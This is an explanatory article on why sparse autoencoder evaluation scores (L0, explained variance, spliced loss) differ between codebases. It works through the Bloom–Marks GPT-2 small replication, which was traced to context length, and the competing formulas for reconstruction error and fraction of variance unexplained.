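# Reproducibility of Sparse Autoencoder Evaluation Metrics

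## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activations of a language model and rewrites each one as a combination of a few active components. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because individual neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu, et al., 2025) attributes this to superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

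Nobody has a list of the true directions to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly score an SAE on how accurately it rebuilds the activations and how many components it uses to do so. But two groups can score the same published SAE and get very different numbers, because the result also depends on the text, where in the model they read the activations, which tokens they count and which formula they apply.

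### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that SAE researchers still use as a test bed, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

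An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. Attention draws on earlier positions, so the activation depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself. The same token therefore has different activations at positions 10 and 900.

At the top of the stack the model converts the residual stream at each position into a probability for every token that might come next. Cross-entropy loss measures how good those probabilities are. For a text of $T$ predictions,

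$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_{t+1}\mid \text{tokens}_{1},\dots,\text{token}_{t}).$$

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.3 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct next token has a geometric mean of about 3.7% across positions.

### The equations

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a Google DeepMind release of more than 2,000 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, define an SAE by an encoder and a decoder:

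$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $n$ entries and $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, $M$ ranges from about 16,000 to about a million. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the value of one latent, and a latent is active on a token when its value is above zero. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. Many papers call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents" to distinguish what the SAE learned from the concepts that the language model supposedly uses.

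Some implementations subtract the decoder bias before encoding, so that the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$. Autoencoders with and without this subtraction can represent the same functions, because the extra term $-W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}$ can be absorbed into $b_{\text{enc}}$, as Gemma Scope did after training. However, the same weight file gives different reconstructions under the two conventions.

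Training minimises a sum of two terms, averaged over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared distance is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The penalty $S$ is small when few latents are active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, an SAE this wide could copy its input through many active latents that explain nothing.

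The main architectures differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative encoder outputs to zero and relies on an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, to push most of the others to zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every encoder output below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent, and its penalty counts the active latents directly.

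If four latents have encoder outputs of 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, ReLU leaves the first three active. TopK with $k=2$ leaves only the first two active, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5. On the next token, JumpReLU might leave all four active or none, while TopK will again leave two.

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the L1 norm instead. This penalty also pushes activations below their correct values, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) calls shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has to reproduce the value 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Training then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half the right value even though it has the right direction and could have reconstructed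 the input perfectly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) avoids this in JumpReLU SAEs by penalising the number of active latents directly and estimating a gradient for the thresholds from encoder outputs close to them.

### One evaluation, step by step

To score an SAE, an evaluator first chooses a corpus, cuts it into sequences and tokenises it. They also decide on the context length (how long each sequence is), whether each sequence starts with a BOS token, a special token that marks the beginning, and whether to pad short sequences. Published practice varies a lot, and two setups can both be valid but test different things. Lieberum and colleagues scored their SAEs on text from the same distribution as the training data, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, trained their SAEs on The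 Pile with 1,024-token sequences but computed the core scores on OpenWebText with 128-token sequences.

Next, the language model runs on the tokens, and the evaluator's code reads the activations at a hook point, a named place in the computation where the model's code calls a function known as a hook. The hook can copy the vector there or overwrite it. Each block has several hook points, and the Gemma Scope SAEs cover three: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The evaluator must use the hook point on which the SAE was trained. Evaluators can get this wrong because the residual stream after one block is the same vector as the residual stream before the next, and libraries number it both ways.

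The SAE then encodes and decodes each activation. Some SAEs take the raw vector and others a rescaled one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries and scales the result to length 1 before passing it to the SAE and before computing any error. The Gemma Scope team also trained on rescaled activations, but then adjusted the weights so that the released SAEs take raw ones. An evaluator who wrongly skips or adds rescaling gives the SAE vectors unlike those it was trained on.

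The evaluator computes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ for each token, then averages over tokens. They must choose which tokens to include and what to divide the error by, since a raw squared error can't be interpreted without some idea of how large the activations are. Karvonen and colleagues exclude BOS, padding and end-of-sequence tokens on the grounds that some SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, were never trained on those positions.

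The last step tests whether the reconstruction error affects the language model's predictions. The evaluator runs the model on the same text again, using the hook to replace each activation with its reconstruction. Every later block computes from these reconstructions, and the evaluator measures the cross-entropy loss of the resulting predictions. The evaluator must choose which positions to substitute, which positions to average the loss over, and what to compare the result with. Gemma Scope reports the increase in loss over the intact model, while SAEBench reports loss recovered, which places the result on a scale from the loss of a deliberately damaged model to that of the intact model.

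Evaluations also differ in how much text they use. Gemma Scope computes its scores on 2,048 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens. SAEBench uses 3,200 of its short sequences, or about 410,000 tokens, to measure the loss, and ten times as many to measure sparsity.

### The three scores

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' spread around their mean that the reconstruction captures. An SAE scores 1 if its reconstruction is perfect, 0 if it always outputs the mean activation, and below 0 if it does worse than that. The complement of explained variance is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which has several formulas in use. Spliced loss is the language model's cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

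The release post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports all three for each layer of the model. The layer 7 SAE has an L0 of 57.29, an explained variance of 93.08% and a spliced loss of 3.45, compared with 3.3 for the intact model. This means that about 57 latents represent 768 numbers, roughly 7% of the variance is lost, and the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 3.7% to 3.2%.

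SAEs with similar explained variance can have different spliced losses, because explained variance depends only on the size of an error and the language model may be far more sensitive to some errors than to others. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU at their three hook points, but the loss rose more when they replaced the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction than when they replaced an attention or MLP output. They conjecture that this is because earlier layers affect all later ones through the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of that stream. They also caution that researchers have not agreed on any reliable measure of SAE quality.

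### Why L0 has to match

Reconstruction gets easier as more latents become active, so explained variance is close to meaningless without the L0. For example, Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline built from principal component analysis, which only rotates the coordinate axes. If every component counts as a latent, this baseline reconstructs activations perfectly and would rank above every SAE in the benchmark on explained variance alone, but its L0 is about equal to the width of the activation.

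The effect is also strong at ordinary sparsity levels. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the encoder outputs of JumpReLU SAEs during training, with a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203, and across all settings reconstruction quality had a correlation of 0.75 with L0. Someone looking only at the reconstruction scores could easily have blamed the noise for damage caused by having fewer active latents. The paper therefore compares only SAEs with an L0 between 240 and 320.

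The usual remedy is to train several SAEs of each kind at different sparsity levels and compare whole curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200. In their own results, the architectures differ clearly in loss recovered below an L0 of 100, but most perform about alike between 100 and 500, so the size of an improvement depends on the L0 at which they are compared. The SAEs should also have the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide but useless SAE could reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation.

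If two groups score the same ReLU or JumpReLU SAE and get clearly different L0 values, they are probably feeding it different inputs, because the number of active latents depends on the incoming activations. Comparing L0 values doesn't help detect this problem with a TopK SAE, because its L0 is $k$ for almost any input.

### Same code, same score, same latents

SAE researchers use "reproducible" to mean several largely unrelated things. One is that an SAE retrained on the same data with a new random seed learns the same latents, which often doesn't happen. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents.

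A retrained SAE may still get the same score, which is a much weaker requirement than learning the same latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports training runs that were robust to a change of seed, but it covers only two seeds, and each seed also determined the text samples for training and evaluation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents which don't reappear contribute little to explained variance or to the language model's loss, so two SAEs can score alike while a good part of their latents differ.

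Strictly speaking, testing whether an evaluation metric is reproducible involves no retraining. Two groups download the same weights, score them with their own code, and compare the results. Some disagreement is sampling noise, which exists even within one codebase. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this noise for several SAEBench metrics by scoring one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. Little else can make the scores differ, since fixed weights applied to fixed activations give a fixed reconstruction, up to rounding. If both groups used plenty of text and their scores are still far apart, they made at least one of the choices above differently, and they can find it by changing one choice at a time.

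## A failed replication on GPT-2 small and its cause

On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and the table of scores that supplied the layer 7 figures above. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher with his own SAEs and evaluation code, downloaded the weights and tried to reproduce two rows of the table. His spliced losses were so much worse than Bloom's that both suspected a bug. They tried to track it down by exchanging comments under the post, and much of that exchange is still available on the Alignment Forum page *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*.

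Within a day of the release, a reader found a bug in Bloom's training code for ghost gradients, a method of reviving latents that never activate. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* carries a notice about the bug. The bug could not explain the gap, because Marks and Bloom were scoring the same finished weights.

### The two sets of scores

Marks chose layers 1 and 7 pseudo-randomly. He first ran his evaluation on a corpus that he did not name in his comment. At Bloom's prompting, he then ran it on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which Bloom had trained the SAEs.

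| Layer | Score | Published | Marks, first run | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained variance | 98.37% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | L0 | 14.68 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 1 | L1 norm of the latents | 41.04 | 44 | 40 |
| 1 | Latents ever active | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | Spliced loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | Explained variance | 93.08% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 | L0 | 57.29 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| 7 | L1 norm of the latents | 138.05 | 137 | 125 |
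| 7 | Latents ever active | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| 7 | Spliced loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

The intact model's loss is about 3.3. In Bloom's figures, the layer 1 SAE barely raises it. In Marks's first run, the SAE raises it by about 2.65, and the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 3.7% to 0.26%. One commenter under the post considered even Bloom's largest published increase, a little under 0.3, to be substantial, because a gap of 0.3 on The Pile roughly separates Pythia 410M from Pythia 2.8B, a model nearly seven times as large. A reply pointed out that the corpora and tokenisers differ, so the comparison is loose. Marks's layer 1 increase is about nine times the 0.3 gap.

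Marks's first run left 8% of the variance unexplained at layer 1, about five times the 1.63% in Bloom's table. At layer 7 it left 18% unexplained, compared with 6.92% in the table. These gaps look smaller when the results are given as explained variance.

Marks considered the L0 and L1 norm results to be in agreement, which already suggested that both evaluations were feeding the SAEs similar activations. He dismissed the difference in how many latents were ever active because he had checked only 8,192 tokens, and many latents activate on fewer than one in a thousand.

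The remaining discrepancy was in the spliced loss, and Marks gave even odds on whose code was wrong. In support of his own number, he argued that his measured reconstruction error was rather high, and that a poor reconstruction of the residual stream should damage the model's predictions. Bloom gave an 80% chance that a simple bug explained Marks's results. He thought the most likely cause was the wrong activations, followed by text with a lot of padding, then a different dataset.

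### Possible errors in Bloom's evaluation

Marks had skimmed Bloom's code and noticed that it computed the variance of the activations without first subtracting their mean. This overstates the variance and therefore explained variance, and Marks thought it probably accounted for his own lower percentages. Bloom agreed that he had left out the centring, but when he recomputed explained variance with the mean subtracted, he got very similar results for these SAEs. The gap in explained variance therefore needed another explanation. The mistake also could not explain the gap in spliced loss, which does not involve the variance.

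Bloom first guessed that he had evaluated on too little text. His published losses came from a small batch at the end of training, which could have given a low loss by chance. He reran the evaluation over more batches and the loss stayed low. The published table also makes chance an unlikely explanation. The spliced loss runs from 3.32 to 3.57 across the twelve layers, and sampling error would have had to lower the layer 1 loss by more than 2 while leaving plausible values at the neighboring layers.

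This rerun had a limitation that neither of them noted at the time. Bloom used more text but still cut it into the same short sequences. Evaluating on more batches reduces random error, but it cannot reveal a difference between one's own setup and someone else's.

Marks also wondered whether Bloom had included padding tokens when averaging the loss. These tokens are easy to predict, so including them would make the average loss misleadingly low. Bloom replied that his data had hardly any padding and that he suspected Marks's data did. Neither of them tested this, and they moved on from the idea only after finding a better explanation.

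As further evidence for his own figures, Bloom pointed to text he had generated from GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstructions in place, which read about as well as the intact model's. He thought this ruled out losses as high as those Marks was reporting. It was good evidence that the SAE worked under some conditions. However, a short sample would have read well even if the SAE failed further into a long text, so the check was compatible with both sets of figures.

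### Possible errors in Marks's evaluation

The first possible cause on Bloom's list was the wrong hook point. His SAEs take the residual stream as it enters a block, so "layer 0" means the embeddings and "layer 1" means the stream after the first block, block 0. Someone who read the stream at the end of block 1 would give the layer 1 SAE the activations for layer 2.

Marks had already checked for this. He extracted activations with the nnsight library, and in his notebook he found that they were identical to those from TransformerLens, the library whose hook names Bloom was using. He also told Bloom that the sparsity statistics broadly matched, which would be unlikely if he had picked the wrong layer. These two checks make it very unlikely that he read activations from the wrong hook point, but they do not show that his code wrote the reconstructions back correctly.

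The corpus was easier to test. After the switch to OpenWebText (last column of the table), L0 fell from 17.5 to 15 at layer 1 (published: 14.68) and from 65.4 to 59.2 at layer 7 (published: 57.29), which closed most of the gap. Explained variance rose by 3 points at layer 1 and 4 points at layer 7. Mean squared error fell from 0.11 to 0.069 at layer 1 and from 1.1 to 0.81 at layer 7. So the corpus caused part of the disagreement over reconstruction.

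But the spliced loss rose by 0.5 at layer 1 and by 0.09 at layer 7, even though the SAEs now reconstructed the activations better. If a mismatched corpus had caused the high loss, the loss should have fallen along with the reconstruction error. Marks did not give the intact model's loss on either corpus, so part of the rise could come from one text being harder to predict than the other, but the corpus clearly was not the main cause.

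I'd be wary of a replication that didn't measure spliced loss. The layer 1 SAE's spliced loss is nearly double the published value and far worse than that of the layer 7 SAE, which explains only 86% of the variance. Yet many people would accept the layer 1 SAE as a successful reproduction based on its other OpenWebText results, an L0 of 15 against a published 14.68 and an explained variance of 95% against 98%.

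Marks next proposed that Bloom use Bloom's code to score SAEs that Marks had trained on a small Pythia model. If Bloom's spliced losses were much better than Marks's for the same SAEs, the two codebases were computing the loss differently. If they were much worse, something was going wrong in moving an SAE from one codebase to the other.

Bloom loaded one of Marks's SAEs and got a high L0, a high L1 norm and a large error. At first he attributed this to the decoder bias, which his code subtracts from the activations before encoding. He believed that Marks's code did not subtract it, and the scores became reasonable when he cancelled the subtraction.

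Marks replied with the lines of his code that subtract the bias too. His notebook had confirmed that Bloom's SAEs gave the same outputs for the same inputs in both codebases, and shifting the inputs by the bias in either direction made his results worse. Bloom then tried his correction on all of Marks's residual stream SAEs. It helped with only some of them, and he withdrew the explanation. A real difference in convention would have affected all the SAEs in much the same way, so testing more than the first SAE exposed the mistake. Nobody in the thread established why the first one had loaded badly.

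Marks also suggested running the substitution code with the original activations in place of the reconstructions. The loss should then equal the intact model's, about 3.3, and any other value would mean the substitution was faulty. Neither of them reported a result. The check is worth running in any replication, but it would probably not have revealed the cause of this failure, because GPT-2 small performs well on long sequences when its own activations are put back.

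### Sequence length

Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. He had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got reconstruction scores close to Bloom's. Marks first inferred that Riggs was handling padding and tokenisation more as Bloom did, which was nearly right. Riggs then found that the SAEs performed well up to a context length of 128 tokens and markedly worse beyond it.

Bloom had trained and evaluated on sequences of 128 tokens. Marks's code did not limit sequence length, so most positions in a long text lay outside the range the SAEs had been trained on. When Marks restricted his sequences to 128 tokens, he replicated Bloom's results. He also reproduced Riggs's plot of the deterioration for the layer 1 SAE. His own Pythia SAEs did not deteriorate in this way. He was not sure why, but guessed that the cause was either how the two models represent position or his having trained on sequences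 of varying length.

This was a much stronger test than the earlier ones because Marks kept his own code and changed one setting. If his loss calculation, hook point or way of loading the weights had been at fault, shortening the text would not have fixed the problem. Padding is the one cause that the test does not cleanly separate from text length. Texts of different lengths need filler when they share a batch, and cutting them all to 128 tokens removes most of it. Riggs's finding provides the missing evidence, since he saw the scores decline with length in a setup that otherwise agreed with Bloom's.

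Some arithmetic shows how an average can hide this. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens. Suppose that all of Marks's sequences were that long and that the first 128 positions had the published layer 1 loss of 3.33. To reach his first average of 5.95, the other 896 positions would need a mean loss of

$$\frac{1024 \times 5.95 - 128 \times 3.33}{896} \approx 6.3.$$

With sequences of 256 tokens, the second half would need a mean of about 8.6 to produce the same average. Quite different failures could therefore produce that average, and Marks did not report his sequence length.

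### What the shorter sequences explained

Bloom and Marks got different spliced losses because they evaluated the SAE on sequences of different lengths. Neither had a bug in his loss calculation. Bloom's 3.33 was accurate for 128-token sequences, and Marks's 5.95 was accurate for longer ones.

The mean squared errors had differed for another reason. Bloom had published his in a separate training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*. Marks worked out that the two codebases scaled the error differently, mainly because Bloom divided it by the variance of the activations. Marks called this mostly benign. The difference in how many latents were ever active came largely from Marks's small sample, and changing the corpus removed most of the difference in L0.

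The gap in explained variance is harder to explain. Centring made little difference, and scaling cancels out of the ratio. The corpus accounted for 3 or 4 points, which leaves about 3 points at layer 1 and 7 at layer 7. Marks said he could replicate the results, which may include explained variance, but he explained the effect of length only for the spliced loss and posted no table of scores at 128 tokens. His explained variance and L0 may not have come from the same long sequences as his loss. Bloom had noticed that the number of active latents sometimes grows during a prompt, so longer sequences might have raised L0, but Marks's L0 on OpenWebText was almost identical to the published one.

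The thread identifies a cause but doesn't measure it very precisely. Marks scored two of the twelve SAEs, and nobody reported how much of the increase came from each part of a long sequence or how much the scores vary between samples of text.

The documentation would not have helped him find the problem sooner. The release post's list of settings includes the number of latents, the sparsity coefficient, the learning rate, the corpus and the number of training tokens, but not the context length. The model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, which Bloom posted on Hugging Face under the name jbloom, also omits it. Anyone who followed either description exactly could still have obtained Marks's numbers.

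Marks was undecided about which figure researchers should publish. The SAEs did well at the task Bloom had trained them for, and Marks thought the scores should reflect that. But people who plugged the SAEs into GPT-2 small and ran it on ordinary text would soon get very bad results without knowing why. He suggested reporting the increase in loss both at the training length and on sequences of arbitrary length.

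## Reconstruction error and explained variance

Marks and Bloom agreed on the GPT-2 small losses once they used the same text length, but nobody fully accounted for the gap in explained variance. Different formulas may be one cause of such gaps, because researchers use the names "mean squared error" and "explained variance" for several different quantities.

All the formulas use $N$ tokens, each with an activation $x_n$ of $d$ entries and a reconstruction $\hat{x}_n$. The error on token $n$ is the vector $e_n = x_n - \hat{x}_n$, and its squared length $\lVert e_n\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of its $d$ entries. The formulas differ in how they combine these errors and in what they divide by.

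### Mean squared error

Mean squared error (MSE) always averages over tokens. Some evaluators sum over the entries of the activation and others average over them:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\lVert e_n\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{n}\lVert e_n\rVert^2.$$

Karvonen and colleagues write the reconstruction term of the training objective as a sum of squared errors, and *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a write-up of SAE training experiments, calls this sum the MSE. PyTorch's built-in MSE function averages over every entry by default. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the sum is 768 times the average, and the same SAE can have an MSE of 38.4 in one codebase and 0.05 in another. This mismatch is easy to recognise because the ratio is exactly the width of the activation. It also matters when retraining an SAE from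 published settings, because a sparsity coefficient of 0.01 with an averaged error is equivalent to 7.68 with a summed one.

Some code computes reconstruction error without squaring the distances. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller define "MSE loss" in *dictionary_learning*, a library for training SAEs, as the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and say that the file `evaluation.py` measures it. The code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) includes a copy of the library in which `evaluation.py` computes `l2_loss` as the average unsquared distance, $\lVert e_n\rVert$.

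The copy also contains a test with expected scores for two small SAEs on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries. The TopK SAE's expected `l2_loss` is 4.36. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this SAE's summed MSE is at least 19.0 and its averaged MSE at least 0.037. A paper could report any of these three quantities as "reconstruction error". The plain distance also makes SAEs look more alike. In the same test, the ReLU SAE has 1.56 times the `l2_loss` of the TopK SAE but leaves 2.4 times as much variance unexplained.

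Even when two groups use the same formula, the MSE depends on how large the activations are. Doubling every activation and its reconstruction would quadruple the MSE. The loss is therefore inconsistent across layers, which *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* treats as a flaw in the original SAE implementation. In Marks's OpenWebText scores for GPT-2 small, the MSE at layer 7 was about 12 times the MSE at layer 1 (0.81 against 0.069), but the share of variance left unexplained was only about 3 times as large (14% against 5%). The remaining factor of about 4 is presumably because the activations at layer 7 have more variance.

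Evaluators can remove this dependence by rescaling the activations, but rescaling conventions also vary. The training option in *dictionary_learning* scales activations so that their mean squared length is 1. The copy used by Pach and colleagues has an evaluation option that scales them to a mean length of $\sqrt{d}$, which makes a summed MSE roughly $d$ times larger than under the training option.

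The other remedy is to divide the error by the variance of the activations, as Bloom did. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) if both quantities are summed over the entries or both are averaged over them. Otherwise, the result is again wrong by a factor of 768.

### Three ways to average the fraction of variance unexplained

FVU compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean activation $\mu$. The usual formula adds up each kind of error over all tokens and then divides once:

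$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_n.$$

This is the ratio of totals. Subtracting it from one gives the multi-dimensional version of $R^2$ from regression, which is how *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) defines its reconstruction score.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, found that other SAE code divides first and averages afterwards. The per-token average computes a separate ratio for every token:

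$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

He also lists a version, which Josh Engels had pointed out to him, that computes a ratio for every entry of the activation vector. Writing $e_{nj}$ for entry $j$ of the error on token $n$, the per-dimension average is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_n e_{nj}^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj}-\mu_j)^2}.$$

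Explained variance can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed from totals or averaged over per-token ratios. For example, two tokens from a larger sample lie at squared distances of 1 and 100 from the sample mean, and the SAE reconstructs them with squared errors of 0.5 and 5. The ratio of totals is $5.5/101 = 0.054$, so the explained variance is 94.6%. The per-token ratios are 0.5 and 0.05, which average 0.275, so the explained variance is 72.5%. The second figure is lower because the token near the mean has the larger relative error, and it gets half the weight in the per-token average but hardly affects the totals.

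Adding a third token almost at the mean, with a squared distance of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.5, barely changes the ratio of totals, which gives an explained variance of 94.1%. But the third token's own ratio is 50, which raises the per-token average to 16.85 and gives an explained variance of −1,585%.

The two formulas are more closely related than these numbers suggest. Write $s_n$ for a token's squared distance from the mean and $r_n$ for its ratio. Then

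$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_n s_n r_n}{\sum_n s_n},$$

so the ratio of totals is also an average of the per-token ratios, with more weight on tokens far from the mean. The formulas agree if the SAE's relative error is unrelated to that distance. If instead the absolute error $\lVert e_n\rVert^2$ is unrelated to the distance, then on a large sample

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{1}{s_n}\Big) \ge 1.$$

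The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so the conversion factor is the same for every SAE at a given layer. If half the tokens have $s_n = 50$ and half have $s_n = 150$, the factor is 1.33. An SAE with 90% explained variance under the ratio of totals then has 86.7% under the per-token average.

Heimersheim computed both versions of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for a set of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and found them approximately proportional, with a different factor at each layer. He concluded that the choice makes little difference to a comparison of SAEs as long as everyone uses the same formula. That seems right for SAEs at one layer, but it is less safe across layers, where the factor changes, or for a new kind of SAE that reconstructs activations near the mean unusually well or badly. Even when the two versions are proportional, an FVU from one formula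 can't be compared directly with an FVU from the other.

The per-dimension average gives every entry of the activation the same weight, however little it varies. Suppose one of 512 entries has a variance of 1,000 and the SAE misses 1% of it, while each of the other 511 has a variance of 1 and the SAE misses 20%. The ratio of totals gives an explained variance of 92.6%, because the one large entry accounts for two thirds of the total variance. The per-dimension average gives 80.0%. It also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the activations and the SAE's weights together would not affect the quality of the reconstruction or the scores from the other two formulas, but it would generally change the per-dimension average.

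Someone can get the per-dimension average without choosing it, because the explained variance function in the metrics library TorchMetrics uses it by default. TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance* lists `uniform_average` as the default for targets with several dimensions. The `variance_weighted` option instead weights each dimension's score by that dimension's variance, which cancels the separate denominators and gives a ratio of totals.

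### What the mean does to the score

Leaving out the mean subtraction is an easy mistake, and it always flatters the SAE. If $V$ is the variance of the activations summed over entries, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n\rVert^2 = V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

An uncentred formula therefore divides the error by $V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ instead of $V$. This makes the normalised error too small by a factor of $1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2/V$, which is also the same for every SAE evaluated on those activations. A predictor that always outputs the mean should have an explained variance of 0, but the uncentred formula gives $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(V+\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$.

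Since the factor applies to the unexplained part, the mistake adds few percentage points to the explained variance of a good SAE. With $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/V = 0.4$, a true explained variance of 70% comes out as 78.6%, and a true 98% as 98.6%. This may partly explain why Bloom saw almost no change when he added the centring to his GPT-2 small evaluation.

The mean in FVU is an average over tokens, with one value per vector entry. The normalisation that Gao and colleagues apply instead subtracts the average of the 768 or so entries within each vector, which doesn't centre the data for FVU. Their setup also gives every activation length 1, so the MSE summed over entries equals the uncentred FVU.

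An evaluator also has to decide which tokens to average over. Code that processes text in batches often uses each batch's own mean $\mu_b$. For a batch of $B$ tokens,

$$\sum_{n\in b}\lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2 = \sum_{n\in b}\lVert x_n-\mu_b\rVert^2 + B\,\lVert\mu_b-\mu\rVert^2,$$

so the batch mean leaves out any variation between batches and makes the denominator smaller. If the batch consists of independently drawn tokens, the expected loss is only a fraction $1/B$ of the variance, or 0.02% for 4,096 tokens. It can be much larger if each batch is a single document, because tokens from one document tend to have something in common. If a tenth of the variance lies between documents, an FVU of 10% becomes 11.1%.

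Averaging the batches' scores brings back a milder form of the per-token problem. Suppose the total squared error is 10 in each of two batches, and the total squared distance from the mean is 100 in one and 400 in the other. The average of the two ratios is 6.25%, while the ratio of the totals is 4%. Larger batches usually resemble one another more, so this gap shrinks as the batches grow. An evaluator can avoid both problems by summing each quantity over the whole sample and then dividing once.

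The mean of the errors matters as well. Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*, another documentation page for TorchMetrics, defines the score as $1-\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat{y})/\mathrm{Var}(y)$, where $y$ is the target and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. The numerator is the variance of the residuals, which measures their spread around their own mean $\bar{e}$. The ratio of totals above uses the residual sum of squares, which measures their distance from zero. The two differ by the squared length of the average error:

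$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\lVert e_n\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\lVert e_n-\bar{e}\rVert^2 + \lVert\bar{e}\rVert^2.$$

The same ambiguity has come up outside interpretability. According to a bug report for the data-processing system Apache Spark, Spark's regression metrics used the residual variance where the standard definition uses the residual sum of squares, and the two coincide only when the predictor is unbiased.

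Training normally keeps $\bar{e}$ small for an SAE, since the decoder bias can absorb any constant error on the training data. But a bug in a replication can introduce a constant offset, which does not change the residual variance. Suppose the code encodes the activations correctly but doesn't add $b_{\text{dec}}$ after decoding. Every reconstruction is then off by the same vector. The MSE and an FVU based on the residual sum of squares both rise, but the residual-variance score is the same as for a correctly loaded SAE.

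### The K-means comparison

Heimersheim ran into two of these problems in one experiment. He had initially taken the high explained variance of SAEs as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of a few sparse components. To test this, he compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and reconstructs each activation as the centre of its group. Clustering assumes no composition because it assigns each token to a single cluster, like an SAE with an L0 of 1.

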